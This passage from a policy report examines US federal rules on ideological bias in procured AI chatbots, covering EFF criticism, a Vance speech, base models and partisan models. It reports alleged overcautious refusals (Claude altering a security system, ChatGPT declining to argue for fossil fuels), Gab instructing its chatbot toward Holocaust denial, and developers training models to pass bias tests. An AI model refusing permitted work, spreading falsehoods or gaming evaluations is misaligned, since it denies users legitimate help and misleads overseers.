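The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objects to the whole approach. It accepts that the First Amendment lets the government choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but argues that the government may not use its purchases to influence what everyone else can get. Government contracts are valuable enough that companies will change their products to win them, and those changes often reach ordinary users. EFF also expects developers to abandon work on reducing racial and gender bias, which would make their models less accurate. In a later comment on GSA's first draft, EFF (2026) and several other groups accused the administration of trying to "weaponize the federal procurement process".

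The argument about spillover is strong where compliance requires training, because few companies would train a separate model for the government if they could change the one they sell to everybody. The argument is weaker where a system prompt is enough, since a vendor can write one for government users and leave its public chatbot alone. EFF's prediction about accuracy also depends on what developers change. Preventing a model from drawing Black Vikings would make it more accurate, but no longer testing whether it recommends harsher sentences for Black defendants could make it less accurate.

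EFF wrote its main objection before the OMB memo and the GSA clause. Neither lists approved opinions, so the pressure is less direct, but a vendor may still guess what an administration wants to hear. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which joined EFF's comment, told Will that the final clause was better balanced but still left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor".

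On the day of the order, the administration added to the suspicion by publishing an AI Action Plan that directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its voluntary guide on managing risk. A former official quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts,’* (2025) took this as a hint that developers should remove such material from their models' data, which would itself introduce bias. That is a lot to infer from edits to a voluntary guide, but a company that wants federal contracts could draw the same conclusion.

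### Vance's speech and a reply

Vice President JD Vance went further than the order in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the "possible exception" of Musk, are "extremely progressive in their politics", according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He warned that without accountability to the public, they will "embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response". As an example, he said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender.

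Four days later, Molloy replied in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic that Vance had exempted "the one guy who's been caught doing it" (*The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, 2026).

Molloy is right about the exemption. The clearest public evidence of a company giving its chatbot political instructions concerns Musk's Grok, so a rule against intentionally encoded judgments should apply to Grok first. But "con" is too strong a word, since most tests do find that the leading chatbots lean left. Vance is wrong to treat that lean as proof of a plan, because web text and raters' preferences can produce it without anyone intending to spread a worldview. If the security system incident happened as Vance described, it could be the result of an overcautious safeguard, like ChatGPT's refusal to argue for fossil fuels, and a single case doesn't show how often Claude does such things.

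### A base model with no trained voice

A base model with no assistant training does well on the order's rule against intentionally encoding partisan judgments, because its maker has skipped most of the steps that could encode them. The main exception is the choice of training text. A maker who deliberately removed one party's arguments from that text would break the rule even without any post-training.

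Truth-seeking is harder for a base model because it continues documents instead of answering questions. If a prompt resembles a post on a conspiracy forum, the model will likely continue with more conspiracy theories. It also hasn't been trained to admit uncertainty. GSA's requirement to "design, train, and configure" a model for factual answers seems to rule out selling an unmodified base model to an agency that wants a chatbot. The vendor would have to add at least a system prompt and probably some fine-tuning.

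It is also unclear when a user has "prompted" a judgment. The Llama 3.1 base model completed "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy, although the prompt included only the subject and no request to take a side. The published wording also doesn't specify how many such completions are allowed. If a base model did this on 3% of neutral prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts would produce about 30 cases.

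OMB's requirements apply to any model an agency buys, even one it plans to modify, so a paid base model isn't exempt. They don't apply to a model under a free, open-source licence such as Grok-1's, though agencies should still check it against the principles before using it. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA counts a model as "fully open" only if its training data and code are public as well as its weights. Contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to the makers of such models. Olmo 3 probably qualifies, but Grok-1 would not because xAI kept its training data private.

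### A model that is openly partisan

A vendor might instead offer a chatbot trained to be conservative and labeled as such, like GIPPR, which introduces itself as a "right conservative AI". The order's exception appears to allow this, because the label makes the chatbot's ideological judgments "readily accessible". But the same principle requires a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, and a label doesn't make a partisan chatbot neutral. The order's disclosure section supports the more permissive reading, since it describes the principle as a requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments.

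Giving a contracting officer the system prompt may satisfy the agency, but the exception requires disclosure to the end user. Someone who asks a benefits agency's chatbot about welfare reform won't see that prompt, so the chatbot itself would have to disclose its slant.

A model that openly describes its politics must still meet the truth-seeking principle. For example, it would fail if it repeated the false claim that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, which Gab instructed its chatbot to believe.

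Read literally, the rules treat an openly progressive chatbot the same way. In practice it may face more risk, because the order calls DEI "pervasive and destructive" and names no conservative equivalent. An official who used the order's examples as a checklist would find more faults in the progressive model, but would have less reason to if they worked only from OMB's version of the principle.

### What contracting officers decide

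The officer handling a purchase decides how many documents to request beyond OMB's minimum and whether to add the new terms to an existing contract. Officials also have to decide what "ideological" means. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she supports testing models for bias but doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could apply the phrase to any content they dislike. One agency might treat the statement that people are warming the planet as ideology, while another might treat it as the accurate answer that the truth-seeking principle requires.

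The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot is partisan can complain but can't sue under the order.

Agencies could make their decisions more consistent by testing every model with the same pairs of requests, one from each political side, and setting the pass mark before seeing the results. The widely available tests that BSA requested would let vendors check the outcome, but developers could also train their models to pass them. An agency could avoid this by publishing most of its questions and withholding a few until the contract ends.
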